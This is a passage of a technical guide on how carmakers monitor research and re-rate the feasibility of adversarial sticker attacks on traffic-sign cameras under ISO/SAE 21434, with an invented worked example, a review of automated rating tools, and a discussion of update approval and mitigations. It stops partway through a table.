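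The release of a base model is easy to miss because a search for new attacks won't find it. Suppose a supplier built its sign reader by fine-tuning a commercial vision model that outsiders could not download, and the team gave 7 points for knowledge of the item. If the owner then publishes the model, or someone leaks it, an attacker can compute adversarial patches on a network closely related to the one in the car. The team therefore has to watch for news of the model itself.

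Changes to the product should be the easiest to catch, since the manufacturer or its supplier makes them. ISO requires an analysis whenever a company plans to modify an existing component or reuse it in a different operational environment. For a sign reader, that could mean a new camera, a retrained model or sales in a country with different signs. Some changes affect the impact of an attack but not its feasibility. If a sign reader that only displayed the speed limit starts to control the car's speed, the sticker is no easier to make, but a misread sign can do much more harm.

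Incidents can reveal attacks that researchers did not consider worth publishing. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This required no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, and it worked within minutes. It would score at most 1 point on the automotive scale if access to a taxi in the street counts as easy. A team that had rated this kind of interference from the research literature alone could have rated it very inaccurately.

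Breier and Hou give a shorter list for hardware attacks. In their method, the team decides how much evidence it needs to support a claim that a component resists an attack. The team revisits that choice when the architecture or the types of attacker considered change, when it adds to its inventory of secret keys or security decisions (such as whether to accept an update), or when someone publishes an attack on a component family that the product uses. After such a publication, the team may then need test results it can review, even if a summary from the supplier would have been enough before.

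Their list covers some of the events in the table above, but leaves out a broken defence and a newly public base model. It can be short partly because their method normally assumes that the attacker already has a published procedure. A team that rates the first attacker has more events to watch for, because each step that makes the attack easier to repeat can lower the score.

### Too many papers

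Searching for all of these events produces many false alarms. The search mentioned earlier, which covered only defences, found 1,652 candidate papers in ten years, or about three a week. By contrast, the road-test study lists only six works on hiding or faking signs from 2017 to 2024, less than one a year. A broad search gives the team too many papers to review, but a narrow one may find nothing relevant until someone has already fooled a car.

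Suppose a broad search returns 40 papers a week. Spending ten minutes on each takes almost seven hours. If two of the papers then need half a day each of an engineer's time, the total is about 15 hours a week. These numbers are invented, but a large manufacturer could probably spare that much time for all its cameras together. It could not spare that much for each component in every model.

Limiting the search to titles with a word such as "vehicle" or "traffic sign" would discard some of the most important papers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* don't mention cars in their titles, but together they broke or weakened around twenty defences. A team whose sign reader relied on one of those defences would have needed to search for it by name. It makes sense to run two searches, one for attacks on driving systems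 in general and one for the models and defences in the company's products.

Teams should also be careful about deleting search terms that have never matched. Basu and Staron removed "Alfa Romeo" from their search because it returned no vulnerabilities, which was sensible for a study of past records. In continuous monitoring, however, a search for a defence's name may return nothing for three years and then find a paper that breaks that defence.

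Breier and Hou have a useful rule for the next stage. A published attack counts as evidence that a component is exposed only if the demonstration's access and conditions match an attacker the team considers and the configuration it is analysing. For a sign reader, the abstract and the description of the experiment are often enough to check whether the attacker needed the complete model and whether anyone printed the patch or it existed only as pixels. A mismatch is a reason to put the paper on the watch list instead of deleting it, since the next paper may remove the obstacle.

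In the security operations centres that Grimm describes, first-level analysts check whether information is relevant and discard false positives, and more experienced analysts take the difficult cases. Much of the first-level work is reviewing alarms from detection systems. Judging whether an attack on one vision model is likely to work on another takes different knowledge, so a perception engineer should see the papers whose relevance is unclear.

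Language models can now do much of the first reading of new papers. Grimm sees potential for AI to reduce analysts' workload but names trust in its decisions as a challenge. A manufacturer can test a model's reliability without much effort by collecting past papers that its engineers agree were relevant, mixing them with a few hundred that were not, and counting how many relevant papers the model misses. Missed papers matter more than false alarms because a person will see a false alarm and can reject it.

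### What the inventory must contain

A manufacturer can search for a particular model or defence only if it knows which ones are in its cars. ISO requires companies to keep configuration information, such as a bill of materials. An ordinary software bill of materials lists libraries and their versions, so it may record the library that runs the sign reader's neural network but not where the network came from.

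An entry for the invented sign reader would need at least the following:

| What to record | Example | Event it helps to match |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | Commercial vision model, version 3, not public | Release or leak of the model; attack on the same family |
| Training data | Public sign collection plus the supplier's own photographs | Tampering found in the public data; attacks built on models with the same training |
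| Defences relied on | Image cleaning before recognition, credited with 13 points | Break of that defence |
| Camera and later processing | Camera type; memory for signs | Demonstration on a similar system; update that removes the memory |
| Cars and functions that use it | Two models, three software versions; display only | Change in use; finding the affected cars |

The points credited to each defence are probably the most useful detail. Without them, a team that reads about a broken defence knows that its product contains that defence, but not whether the rating depends on it.

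Another field could come from Breier and Hou's inventory of keys, which records whether each secret is unique to one unit or shared by many. A perception model is usually shared, so one entry may cover hundreds of thousands of cars. But regional versions and updates can leave cars running different versions, and an attack that works on one may not work on another. Grimm proposes a database that links vehicle variants with their known risks, vulnerabilities and past incidents. With similar links, an analyst could look up a model by name and find the ratings that depend on it.

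If a supplier doesn't want to reveal its base model or training data, the manufacturer can give the supplier its list of re-rating triggers and ask it to check which ones apply to the component. This keeps the details confidential, but the manufacturer depends on the supplier's diligence and, if the contract doesn't require this check, on its goodwill.

### Reviews on a fixed date

Even a good set of triggers misses some changes because they happen gradually. Graphics cards get cheaper, attack toolkits get easier to use, and AI agents get better at breaking defences, even when nobody publishes a paper about sign readers. Each change may be too small to trigger a new rating, but after two years an attack that once needed an expert may need only a proficient attacker.

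A scheduled review catches this drift. The team asks what score it would give each attack path today, whether or not a trigger has fired. It can also check the triggers, for example by looking for important papers from the past year that the search missed. This fits ISO's requirement for continuous improvement, whose examples include learning from monitoring results.

Scheduled reviews alone are a slow way to correct ratings. If relevant events are spread evenly over the year, a rating that the team reviews annually stays wrong for six months on average and for up to twelve. Reviewing it every quarter cuts the average to six weeks but takes four times the work. If the team instead keeps the annual review and adds triggers that catch 80% of events almost at once, only the remaining 20% have to wait for the review, so the average delay across all events is a little over five weeks. The 80%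 is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for any manufacturer, but the calculation suggests why a company would want both triggers and scheduled reviews.

The review interval can vary by rating. An attack path with 40 points can lose 15 and still have a very low rating, so an annual review is probably enough. The sticker attack's rating could go straight from low to high after one good paper, so a quarterly review is much easier to justify, especially if a crash would be severe.

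## How is a rating redone, step by step?

When a trigger alerts a team to a relevant paper, the team has to decide which of the five scores to change and what evidence is good enough. ISO/SAE 21434 has no procedure for this, but a team can build one from the standard's rating method, the operating process in Grimm's thesis and the rules of evidence that Breier and Hou wrote for hardware attacks.

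The following example is invented, including its figures, tests and staff. A manufacturer sells a car with a traffic-sign camera, and a supplier built the camera's machine learning model. The car adjusts its speed to the limit the camera reports, so the team rates the impact of a falsely high limit as severe. The attack path is a sticker on a speed limit sign. The team rates this path four times over several years.

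| Stage | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 17 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Transfer attack published, but it rarely works on this model | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Improved attack works within a month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Attack code released | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High | 5 |

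### The rating at launch

The engineer in charge of the TARA sets the first rating with a perception engineer from the supplier. They judge that an expert would need up to six months and some restricted information, such as how the camera prepares images for the network. The supplier knows who has access to that information, so it has to confirm the knowledge score. The manufacturer rates the impact, because the supplier may not know what the car does with a wrong speed limit.

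Along with the sum of 27, the team records its actual time estimate (about five months), the reason for that estimate (no published attack works on this kind of model without inside information) and the camera's software version.

The team should also look for an easier way to cause the same harm. Breier and Hou say that one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. As long as the easier path exists, the harder one cannot raise the risk value. The obvious candidate here is a counterfeit sign with a higher number, which a layman could put up in a day for a score of 1. If the team thinks a counterfeit sign would do the same damage, the threat has had a high rating since launch, and no paper about stickers can raise it further. In this case the team treats the two as separate threats, because people would soon report a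 sign with an absurd limit, whereas a small sticker might stay up for weeks and mislead many more cars. Another team could reasonably decide otherwise.

### A known path or an overlooked threat

Three years after launch, researchers publish a transfer attack. They used public models to design stickers that fooled several other sign readers, without any inside information about them.

An analyst in the manufacturer's security operations centre confirms that the paper is relevant, files it as a weakness and gives it a provisional priority. Grimm suggests basing the priority on measures such as the number of affected vehicles or the potential impact. The TARA engineer then finds where the weakness belongs in the existing analysis, and Grimm distinguishes two cases. If an attacker could exploit the weakness in at least one known attack path, the team updates that path's feasibility rating and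 risk value where necessary. If no known path includes the weakness, the original analysts overlooked a threat, and the team has to extend the analysis.

The sticker paper falls under the first case, because the TARA already has a path for altered signs. A paper on projecting the image of a sign onto a blank wall would fall under the second if the TARA covered only changes to real signs. With no existing rating to update, the team would have to write down the new path, rate all five factors from scratch and work out whether the path leads to a damage scenario already in the TARA. It would also make sense to check the analyses of other cameras for the same gap. Grimm recommends a root cause analysis after a case closes. In this example, it might show that the analysts had only considered attackers who touch the sign.

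Grimm treats incidents similarly. If an event matches a known damage scenario, the team updates the impact rating. Otherwise, the team adds a new damage scenario and possibly a new threat scenario.

Matching a paper to a path can take some work. During development, analysts work from the whole vehicle down to its parts, but Grimm expects them to work from a detail up to its effects on the vehicle after they find a vulnerability. The supplier can find out which stickers change the model's output, but the manufacturer has to trace the wrong output to the speed control. Grimm's TARA management process would determine which information goes to suppliers and when, and would let teams working on other cars reuse the results. The standard's work products also need an owner, and VDA has published a matrix of the manufacturer's and supplier's roles for them.

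### The first re-rating

The new attack needs no inside information, so the TARA engineer lowers the knowledge score from 3 to 0. The time score may also need to fall, depending on how hard it is to make the attack work on this camera. The manufacturer asks the supplier to find out.

The supplier rebuilds the attack and prints 40 stickers. Three of them make a stationary camera misread the sign, but none makes a moving car accept the wrong speed limit. Two engineers then spend six weeks trying to improve the stickers, without success. The TARA engineer concludes that an expert would still need more than a month and leaves the time score at 17. The sum is now 24, which raises the feasibility rating to low and the risk value to 3.

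The team also needs a rating to use while the test is running. Breier and Hou's rule is to give no credit for resistance without evidence. For the camera, that would mean assuming that a follower can adapt the attack within a month, which gives a sum of 11 and a high rating. The rating would go from very low to high and back down to low within a few months. That is awkward, but with a severe impact, a temporary high rating with an expiry date seems better than keeping a rating the team already has reason to doubt. Strictly applied, the rule would also have ruled out the launch rating, since no test supported it.

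The team files the paper, the stickers, the software version, the test conditions and the hours worked. It also records the old and new scores, the reasons for them and who approved the change. If the manufacturer retains the risk because of the test result, it says so in the cybersecurity claim. Grimm gives three main grounds for closing a case: an update has solved the problem, the remaining risk is low enough to need no further action, or the weakness turned out not to be a vulnerability. Here the manufacturer accepts the remaining risk and closes the case, but keeps the attack on its watch list.

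### How much a test should count

None of the 40 stickers in the supplier's test fooled a moving car, but this does not show that the camera resists stickers. If 7% of such stickers worked, a test of 40 would still find no working sticker about one time in twenty. At a 7% success rate, an attacker who kept trying stickers on a second-hand camera would have a better than even chance of success within ten attempts. A low success rate is therefore compatible with a short elapsed time. The six weeks of failed improvements are better evidence for the 17 points.

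A test can also fail because the testers rebuilt the attack badly. They should first run their version on a model from the original paper and check that it does about as well as published. The road tests of sign attacks included this check.

What a result is worth also depends on how much the testers knew:

| Testers' access | If the attack works | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| The complete model | Weak evidence that an outsider could do it | Good evidence of resistance to this kind of attack |
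| Only what an outsider could get | Strong evidence for a lower score | Weak evidence of resistance, since another attacker may do better |

Often only the supplier can run a test with the complete model, and it has a commercial interest in seeing the attack fail. The manufacturer can partly guard against this bias by hiring an outside tester or asking for results it can check. Breier and Hou's strongest class of evidence is test results for production-representative hardware and software that the TARA team can review, whoever produced them. A supplier's summary of an evaluation belongs to a weaker class. They require the strongest class when the impact is major or severe and many units share the attacked asset. They wrote the rule for hardware, but a perception model that runs in every car of a type would meet both conditions.

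### An improved attack and its code

A year later, another group publishes a better attack. The supplier repeats its test using only information an outsider could get. Its engineers take three weeks to make a sticker that gets a moving car to accept a limit of 85 in a 35 zone. The time score drops from 17 to 4, and the sum drops to 11. The path now has a high feasibility rating and a risk value of 5. The supplier hands over the sticker and the test log so that the manufacturer can repeat the result on a complete car. The TARA engineer changes the rating, and a manager with authority over product risks decides what to do about the risk.

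The scale rises sharply after one month, so five weeks of work would have left the rating at low. The supplier's engineers know the camera and may work faster than an outsider even without using internal documents. The manufacturer could therefore argue for 17 points, but it should have an outsider repeat the work before relying on that argument.

A higher risk value can also change what the manufacturer monitors. At a risk value of 2, Grimm suggests monitoring only for the threat scenario. At 3, the manufacturer would add the attacker's entry points, and at 5, every step of the attack path. Monitoring every step only partly works for stickers, because the attacker computes and prints them far from any car.

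Six months later, the group releases its code. A test engineer with no background in adversarial examples follows the instructions and makes a working sticker in four days. The TARA engineer lowers the time score to 1 and the expertise score to 3, for a sum of 5. The rating was already high and the risk value already at its maximum, so neither changes, although many more people could now carry out the attack.

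The team should still record the new scores, because they determine how many points a later defence must add to lower the rating. Suppose a change to the camera would force attackers to use specialized equipment, which is worth 4 points. This would raise the updated score from 5 to 9, and the rating would stay high. A team that had stopped updating the scores once the rating was high would still be using 11, so it would calculate 15 and wrongly conclude that the change lowers the rating to medium.

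### When raters disagree

In the invented case, one engineer sets each score, but another might have chosen differently. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) draw on their first few months of using the standard at a company that supplies car manufacturers directly. They find that the standard has limitations in several areas, including realistic and consistent feasibility ratings, and propose more specific interpretations and additional examples. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting also expect different experts to choose different values, and say that a numerical scheme cannot remove that uncertainty. Nobody seems to have published how often automotive analysts disagree about the same attack.

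Two studies from outside the car industry give some idea of how closely raters agree. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 experts ranked attacks by difficulty. Individuals disagreed somewhat, but the average rankings of different groups of experts were very similar. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight people scored the protocol's threats by answering a fixed set of questions. Their answers matched the original rater's severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. However, each threat came with a fixed system architecture, and the raters had practised on two examples. An analyst estimating how many months it takes to adapt a sticker attack has much less information to work with.

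Both results suggest that several people should score an attack independently, using written definitions. Averaging their points can mislead, though. If one analyst gives the improved sticker attack 4 points for time and another gives it 17, their sums are 11 (high) and 24 (low). The average, 17.5, gives a medium rating that neither analyst supports. Finding out why they disagree would be more useful. For example, one may have assumed that the attacker can practise on a second-hand camera, and the team can check whether such cameras are for sale.

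A supplier and a manufacturer may also use different rating methods. Röttgermann and colleagues compared the attack-potential approach with the original HEAVENS method. The two gave the same rating for 189 of the 256 possible combinations of the four factors other than elapsed time, and never differed by more than one level. The original HEAVENS leaves out elapsed time, as HEAVENS 2.0 does, but in the original more points mean a harder attack. However, the researchers did not estimate elapsed time separately for the comparison, but calculated it as half the sum of the other four scores.

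The gap between ratings can be larger when one method estimates time separately. At launch, the sticker attack scores 4 in HEAVENS (2 for an expert, 1 for restricted information and 1 for easy access), which maps to medium feasibility. The team's own rating was very low, two levels below that. The HEAVENS score also stays the same when the work falls from six months to one, so a supplier using it could report in good faith that the improved attack had not changed the rating.

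### Methods that update ratings automatically

Redoing a rating by hand can take weeks, and several research groups have tried to automate parts of the work. Marques and colleagues, for example, took scores from a public catalogue of attack patterns. Their result differed from the standard's for the headlamp example but matched it for a denial-of-service attack. Ratings made this way change only when someone edits the catalogue.

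*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) uses Twitter posts to adjust the ratings in the standard's simplest method, which considers only the attack vector. Its program searches for hashtags such as #dpfdelete, which refers to removing a diesel particulate filter, and measures how much attention the posts get. For reprogramming an engine controller, the program raised the rating of physical attacks above the standard's "very low". The result depends on the period chosen. When the search was limited to recent posts, the program rated attacks through the car's diagnostic port higher instead.

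The framework also estimates how much an attacker could afford to invest. For a device that disables particulate filters on excavators in Europe, Oberti and colleagues multiply 1,406 potential buyers by a price of €360, which gives a market of about €506,000 a year. They deduct €50 per device and divide the rest among three competing sellers, which leaves each seller about €145,000 for development. They conclude that the design should withstand an attacker with that budget.

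This approach suits tampering that owners want and pay for. The framework keeps the standard's ratings for attacks made without the owner's knowledge, such as stickers on signs. Popularity also differs from ease, since many people may want a modification that is hard to make. Oberti and colleagues call the concept preliminary, and they had not yet automated its validation or protected it against fake posts.

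*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DefenseWeaver, a system that uses language models to do much of a TARA. An analyst enters the components, with their software versions and connections, and a threat scenario. The system works out attack paths and scores each step on the standard's five factors, looking up earlier expert scores for similar steps. It took 0.43 minutes per case, versus 36 for human experts, and had produced more than 8,200 attack trees (diagrams of the possible attack paths) for companies including Xiaomi.

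Yang and colleagues report that penetration tests on components from four cars confirmed 11 attack paths. By their own description, the testers could not read the protected firmware in two of these, so nine is a fairer count. They tested only paths rated medium feasibility or higher, so the tests cannot show whether the system rated any easy attacks as hard, which is the error that matters most in an outdated TARA. None of the components was a perception model. Seven experts also judged the attack trees on five criteria, but only part of one criterion covered whether the ratings were reasonable.

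DefenseWeaver can also distort a rating when it combines steps, because for each factor it takes the hardest step in a sequence instead of adding the steps up. If an attacker needs three weeks to rebuild an attack and another three to adapt it, the system counts "up to one month" (4 points), although six weeks of work should score 17. Analysts' corrections go into its library of scores immediately, which helps keep the library current. But if nobody corrects an old score after a new paper appears, the system could copy the outdated estimate into new analyses.

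*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) comes closest to re-rating from the research literature. The owner of a machine learning system fills in a questionnaire about the system and a particular attacker. FRAME then looks up published success rates for similar attacks on similar models. It combines these rates with the answers about feasibility and impact to give each attack a risk score from 0 to 10. Its developers can rerun the literature search at intervals, so new papers can change the scores.

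However, the road tests showed that published success rates are a weak basis for rating attacks on a car. A language model also extracts FRAME's data from the papers, which introduces errors. A manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. FRAME's search covers only selected conferences and journals, so it would miss a demonstration on a company blog.

FRAME also overstates how much defences reduce risk. If adversarial training cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%, the risk score should halve, but FRAME multiplies the old score by 0.3, even though that score already includes the original success rate. In the published example, this lowers a score from 5.984 to 1.795.

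Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems, such as an email malware filter and a satellite communication system, none of them in a vehicle. The systems' own developers and three outside experts agreed with its rankings, and the experts gave it an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. They had seen FRAME's results before judging them, which makes agreement more likely.

None of the three projects compared its ratings with later real-world attacks. Oberti and colleagues note that an industry report confirms the shift towards the diagnostic port, but this supports only that trend, not the ratings themselves. For now, a manufacturer could use such tools to find ratings that need review or to draft an attack path, while its engineers set the scores from test results.

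## What can be done when a rating has risen?

In the invented case, the sticker attack now has a high feasibility rating and a risk value of 5, and the manufacturer has to decide what to do about cars it has already sold. The neural network's susceptibility to stickers is spread over the millions of numbers set during training, so an engineer can't fix it like an ordinary programming error, by finding the faulty lines, correcting them and testing the correction. Nobody knows how to change those numbers to remove the susceptibility without also changing how the network behaves in other ways.

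Retraining can make the model more resistant to attack, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on untouched signs. Suppose the current version reads 99.5% of untouched signs correctly and a more robust version reads 99%. If 200,000 cars each pass 50 speed limit signs a day, the more robust version misreads 50,000 more signs a day than the current one. Most of these errors would do no harm, whereas an attacker chooses which sign the car misreads and what speed limit it reads instead.

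The two versions could behave differently even if they were equally accurate. If each misreads 500 of 100,000 test images, but only 300 of those images are the same, the new version misreads 200 images that the old one read correctly. Engineers have to look at those 200, because some misreadings are more dangerous than others.

The manufacturer must then renew its safety evidence. Grimm describes an approach called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which deals with hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. Engineers search for triggering conditions, the operating conditions in which the system might behave unsafely, which for a camera could include low sun. A retrained model may have different triggering conditions, so the old list is no longer enough.

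### Getting a retrained model approved

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates for vehicles. According to VCA, it has applied in the EU in stages since July 2022. Since July 2026 it has covered new complete vehicles whose manufacturers use updates to change approved characteristics after registration. Before issuing an update, the manufacturer has to assess its effects. For the invented sign reader, the assessment might look like this:

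| Paragraph | What the manufacturer must assess | Retrained sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1.1.5 | Which other systems depend on the updated one | Speed control and the driver's display |
| 7.1.1.7 | Whether the update is compatible with the target cars | Perhaps not with an older camera unit |
| 7.1.1.8 | Whether it changes anything used to approve a system | Depends on what the approval documents describe |
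| 7.1.1.9 | Whether earlier test results still cover the car | Probably not for sign recognition |
| 7.1.1.10 | Whether it affects systems needed for safe operation or alters functions the car had at registration | Probably, because speed control uses the result |

Under paragraph 8.1, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority if the change affects the approved vehicle type's technical performance or the required documentation. The authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or require a further test report. The paragraph sets no deadline for this decision. If an update affects no approved characteristic, the manufacturer can release it without notifying the authority, but must still document its reasoning and confirm that the update passed its tests.

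Grimm takes a stricter view and writes that updates to safety-critical functions require a new approval. Developing an update may take months, and even with automated tests, development and approval would still take time. During that time, a published sticker attack would still work against the cars.

National law can cause further delay, because type approval covers a model while registration covers an individual car. In a presentation for the manufacturer Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) listed as an open point the need to harmonise national and regional laws so that registered cars could receive updates that affect their approval. The UN is still working on this. A proposal from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers apply for separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones.

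A finished update does not reach every car at once. Grimm notes that owners may postpone or reject updates, and that manufacturers differ in how many of a car's components they can update remotely. Under UN Regulation No. 156, an update that requires someone to recalibrate a sensor afterwards may proceed only when a person with the necessary skill is present or in control. This restriction could matter for cameras, and for many owners it would mean a visit to a workshop.

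The regulation also requires a car to restore the previous version, or enter a safe state, if a remote update fails. Restoring the previous version keeps the car working but brings back the vulnerable model.

### Protecting the car without changing the model

The manufacturer can change how the car uses the sign reader's output without changing the sign reader itself. One option is to use the lower of the speed limit it reports and the limit on a digital map. If a sticker causes a 35 sign to be read as 85 and the map gives 35, the car uses 35.

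This rule relies on maps, which can be out of date and may lack temporary limits at roadworks. On a road with no limit in the map, the sticker attack still works with a score of 5, and that one easy path can keep the whole threat scenario's rating high. The rule also makes a different attack more useful, because a sticker that turns a 65 into a 35 would now always override the map, and the car might slow down sharply in fast traffic. The team would have to add that damage scenario to the TARA.

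Other sensors help little with speed limits, because a radar can't read a printed number. They are more useful when an attack hides an object, such as a stopped car, from the camera. But not every car has them. The Next Web's *Your phone gets five years of updates by law* (2026) points out that Tesla relies on cameras alone.

The manufacturer could instead restrict where the function operates. Grimm cites an ISO report that recommends a mode manager for automated driving, which is software that checks whether the system was designed for the current conditions. If it was not, the car turns the function off or brings itself to a reasonably safe state. The manufacturer could similarly let the car act on signs only on motorways, where someone putting a sticker on a sign is more conspicuous. That might raise the access score from 1 to 4, but the total would rise only from 5 to 8, and the feasibility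 rating would stay high.

Reducing the harm is more promising. Suppose the car may slow down by itself after reading a sign, but needs the driver's confirmation before it speeds up. The team might then rate the impact of a falsely high limit as moderate instead of severe. On the standard's example matrix, this lowers the risk value from 5 to 3, even though the sticker is as easy to make as before. The team doesn't have to predict what attackers will learn next, but it should test whether drivers look at the road before they confirm, because the measure depends on it.

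A warning alone is much weaker. Drivers can't tell which small sticker will fool the camera, so a manufacturer can only ask them to check every speed limit themselves. Many will stop doing so after a week without errors. Without a trial showing how drivers behave, a manufacturer would find it hard to justify a lower impact rating based on a warning.

Switching the function off removes the risk and any safety benefit the function provided. It may also conflict with the law. Since July 2024, new cars in the EU have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which alerts drivers who exceed the limit. A manufacturer that disabled the camera's sign reading might therefore have to show that the system still meets the legal requirements using the map instead.

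### Responses approved in advance

Because updates are slow, Grimm proposes that manufacturers build responses into the car during development and have them approved along with it. The security operations centre can then activate them remotely without waiting for a new approval. Components switch between configurations that the manufacturer has already tested. The responses include cutting the car's internet connection, stopping a single software service, recording more data and putting the car into a limp mode with reduced functions.

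An operator selects the cars and sends them a list of actions. Each action has a type, a start time, an end time and, where necessary, a target such as a particular service. Each car translates the actions into settings for its own hardware, because two car models may need different changes to achieve the same result. It reports any action it doesn't support. At the end time, it restores the earlier settings.

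Most of these responses are meant for attacks over a network, and disconnecting a car from the internet would not protect it from a sticker on a sign. For the sign reader, the manufacturer would have to prepare a fallback mode before approval, for example one that still displays the camera's reading but no longer lets it affect the car's speed. Once the improved sticker attack was published, the manufacturer could activate this mode while its engineers worked on a better model. It could also have the cars record more data whenever the map and the camera disagree, which might show whether anyone was using the attack.

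The proposal has had only a small trial. Grimm implemented some of the containment and logging responses in a 1:14-scale model truck and two simulated vehicles, using a headlight system as the example. The trial shows that the mechanism can be built, but not whether an approval authority would accept a set of dormant configurations for a production car, or how many a manufacturer could realistically test.

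A remote switch can also become an attack path. A UK presentation to the UN's cybersecurity task force in April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, raised a related problem. The UN's regulation on automated driving permits remote termination of the driving system, and an operator that has suffered a cyberattack might send unauthorised requests. Grimm's design uses encrypted connections and a separate certificate for each vehicle. A manufacturer would still need to rate the switch in its TARA, because an attacker who gained control of it could affect a whole fleet rather than only the cars that pass a sign with a sticker on it.

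### Recall and acceptance

Some cars can't receive the new software remotely, and others may need a new camera. The manufacturer then has to ask owners to bring their cars in, and some owners won't. In Belgium, sellers of used cars need a history document called Car-Pass. The Brussels Times' *Average age of second-hand cars keeps rising* reports that 13.2% of the documents issued in 2025 showed at least one unresolved recall. The figure is a rough guide because it covers recalls of every kind and only cars that were being sold. But it suggests that a manufacturer shouldn't assume the whole fleet has been repaired after announcing a recall.

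The manufacturer can also accept the risk and record a cybersecurity claim. The claim at launch could rely on the difficulty of the attack, but after the re-rating a new claim has to rest on something else, such as the limited harm a wrong reading can do. It should state this assumption precisely enough for a later team to check it. "The car never accelerates because of a sign without the driver's confirmation" is checkable in a way that "Attacks on signs are unlikely" is not, and an engineer who plans to remove the confirmation can see that doing so would invalidate the claim. If misreading a sign can still cause a severe accident, it is hard to see what acceptable reason the manufacturer could record.

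### Cars that outlast their support

All of this gets harder as the car ages. *Vehicles on European Roads* (2026), a report from ACEA, the European car manufacturers' association, puts the average age of cars in the EU at 12.7 years, with national averages ranging from 8.2 years in Luxembourg to 17.8 in Greece. Cars more than ten years old make up 47% of the fleet in Germany and 73% in Poland. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) gives an average of 12.8 years for cars and light trucks in the United States.

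These are the ages of vehicles still in use, and a vehicle's full service life is longer. S&P Global Mobility reports that about 4.5% of American vehicles are scrapped each year. If that rate and the size of the fleet stayed constant, the average vehicle would last about 22 years.

Manufacturers' public promises are shorter and less definite. Autoblog's *VW promises Android Auto lifetime support, software updates* (2023) reports that the head of Volkswagen's software division spoke of support for up to 15 years, which the company considers the life of a vehicle. The discussion was about Android Auto, which connects a phone to the car's screen, so it is weak evidence of how long anyone will retrain a camera model. The Next Web found in 2026 that no manufacturer states how many years of feature updates a buyer is entitled to. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Aside from Battery Degradation,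 EV's Face Another Threat to Longevity* proposes a legal guarantee of software and security updates for a car's standard lifetime, which it puts at 12 years in the US. The average vehicle on American roads is already older than that, so the guarantee would expire while much of the fleet was still in use.

An old car's processor may also be too slow for a more robust model. If it can run the original sign reader 30 times a second, a model that needs three times as much computation would run 10 times a second. At 100 kilometres an hour, the new model would process 14 images of a sign over the last 40 metres, compared with 43 for the old one. A smaller robust model might be fast enough but less accurate on ordinary signs. Replacing the processor would require a recall, and a compatible part may no longer be available.

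The supplier may have stopped supporting the component or gone out of business. Without the training data and tools, the manufacturer can't retrain the model. It can still change the surrounding software, for example by adding a confirmation step, if it controls that software and can still build it. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to design such restrictions before production ends.

Approval can also be an obstacle, because the manufacturer may want to extend an approval for a model it no longer makes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes changes to thirteen regulations, including Nos. 155 and 156, which would clarify that the rules on discontinued production do not prevent an approval from being extended to update registered cars. The changes would remove a legal doubt but would not require anyone to develop the update.

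### What a new defence has to prove

Suppose the supplier can still retrain the model and delivers a version that defeats every published sticker. As with any new defence, the team can determine how many points it may add to the path's current score of 5 only by testing the model against attackers who know how the defence works.

The testers should have the new model, a description of the defence, the released attack code and the AI tools that a capable attacker would use. They need enough time to support the score the team hopes to claim:

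| Result of the test | Time | Expertise | Access | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proficient tester succeeds within a week | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | High |
| Experts succeed in three weeks | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 | High |
| Experts fail after well over a month | 17 | 6 | 1 | 24 | Low |

A failed two-week test can't justify the last row, because the experts might have succeeded in the third week. Even a longer failed test is evidence about only one team. If the impact is severe, it would be sensible to have a second team try a different approach before restoring the 13 points.

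The team should also check the test. The testers' stickers should work when the defence is removed. A sticker that covers the whole number with a different one should fool the new model too. If it doesn't, there is probably a mistake in the test, because no sign reader can recover a number that is completely covered. The team should also run the final software in a complete car, at normal speeds and in different light, and repeat the tests on ordinary signs.

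A restriction on the car's behaviour needs different evidence. If the team lowers the impact rating because the driver must confirm any increase in speed, it has to show that no wrong reading can bypass the confirmation. Testers can check this without making stickers by feeding false limits directly into the speed control.

When a software update lowers the rating, the lower rating applies only to cars that have the update. If 70% of owners have installed it after six months, the other 30% still drive cars with a high rating. UN Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to record which vehicles an update is for and their last known configuration. The team can start from these records to keep a separate rating for each software version, and can retire the old rating when the last car with the old software has been updated or scrapped.

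## Should a rating allow for attacks that do not exist yet?

When the invented car went on sale, the sticker attack had a very low feasibility rating. Four years later the rating was high, and the manufacturer had to protect cars it had already sold. The engineers could have guessed at launch that the attack would get easier, and they might have designed the car differently if the rating had reflected that guess.

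A manufacturer could handle future attacks in four ways. It could rate only what attackers can do today and rely on monitoring for the rest. It could rate each attack as if someone had already published the method. It could design to a target that leaves a margin for future research. Or it could give each attack path two ratings, one for today and one for the end of the car's service life.

### Which advances a team can foresee

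Once a method exists, it is reasonable to expect that someone will make it cheaper, release the code or get it to work on similar models. Nobody can say when, but a team can work out in advance what each advance would do to the score. The invented sticker attack started at 27 points:

| Advance | Change in points | Sum if nothing else changes | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
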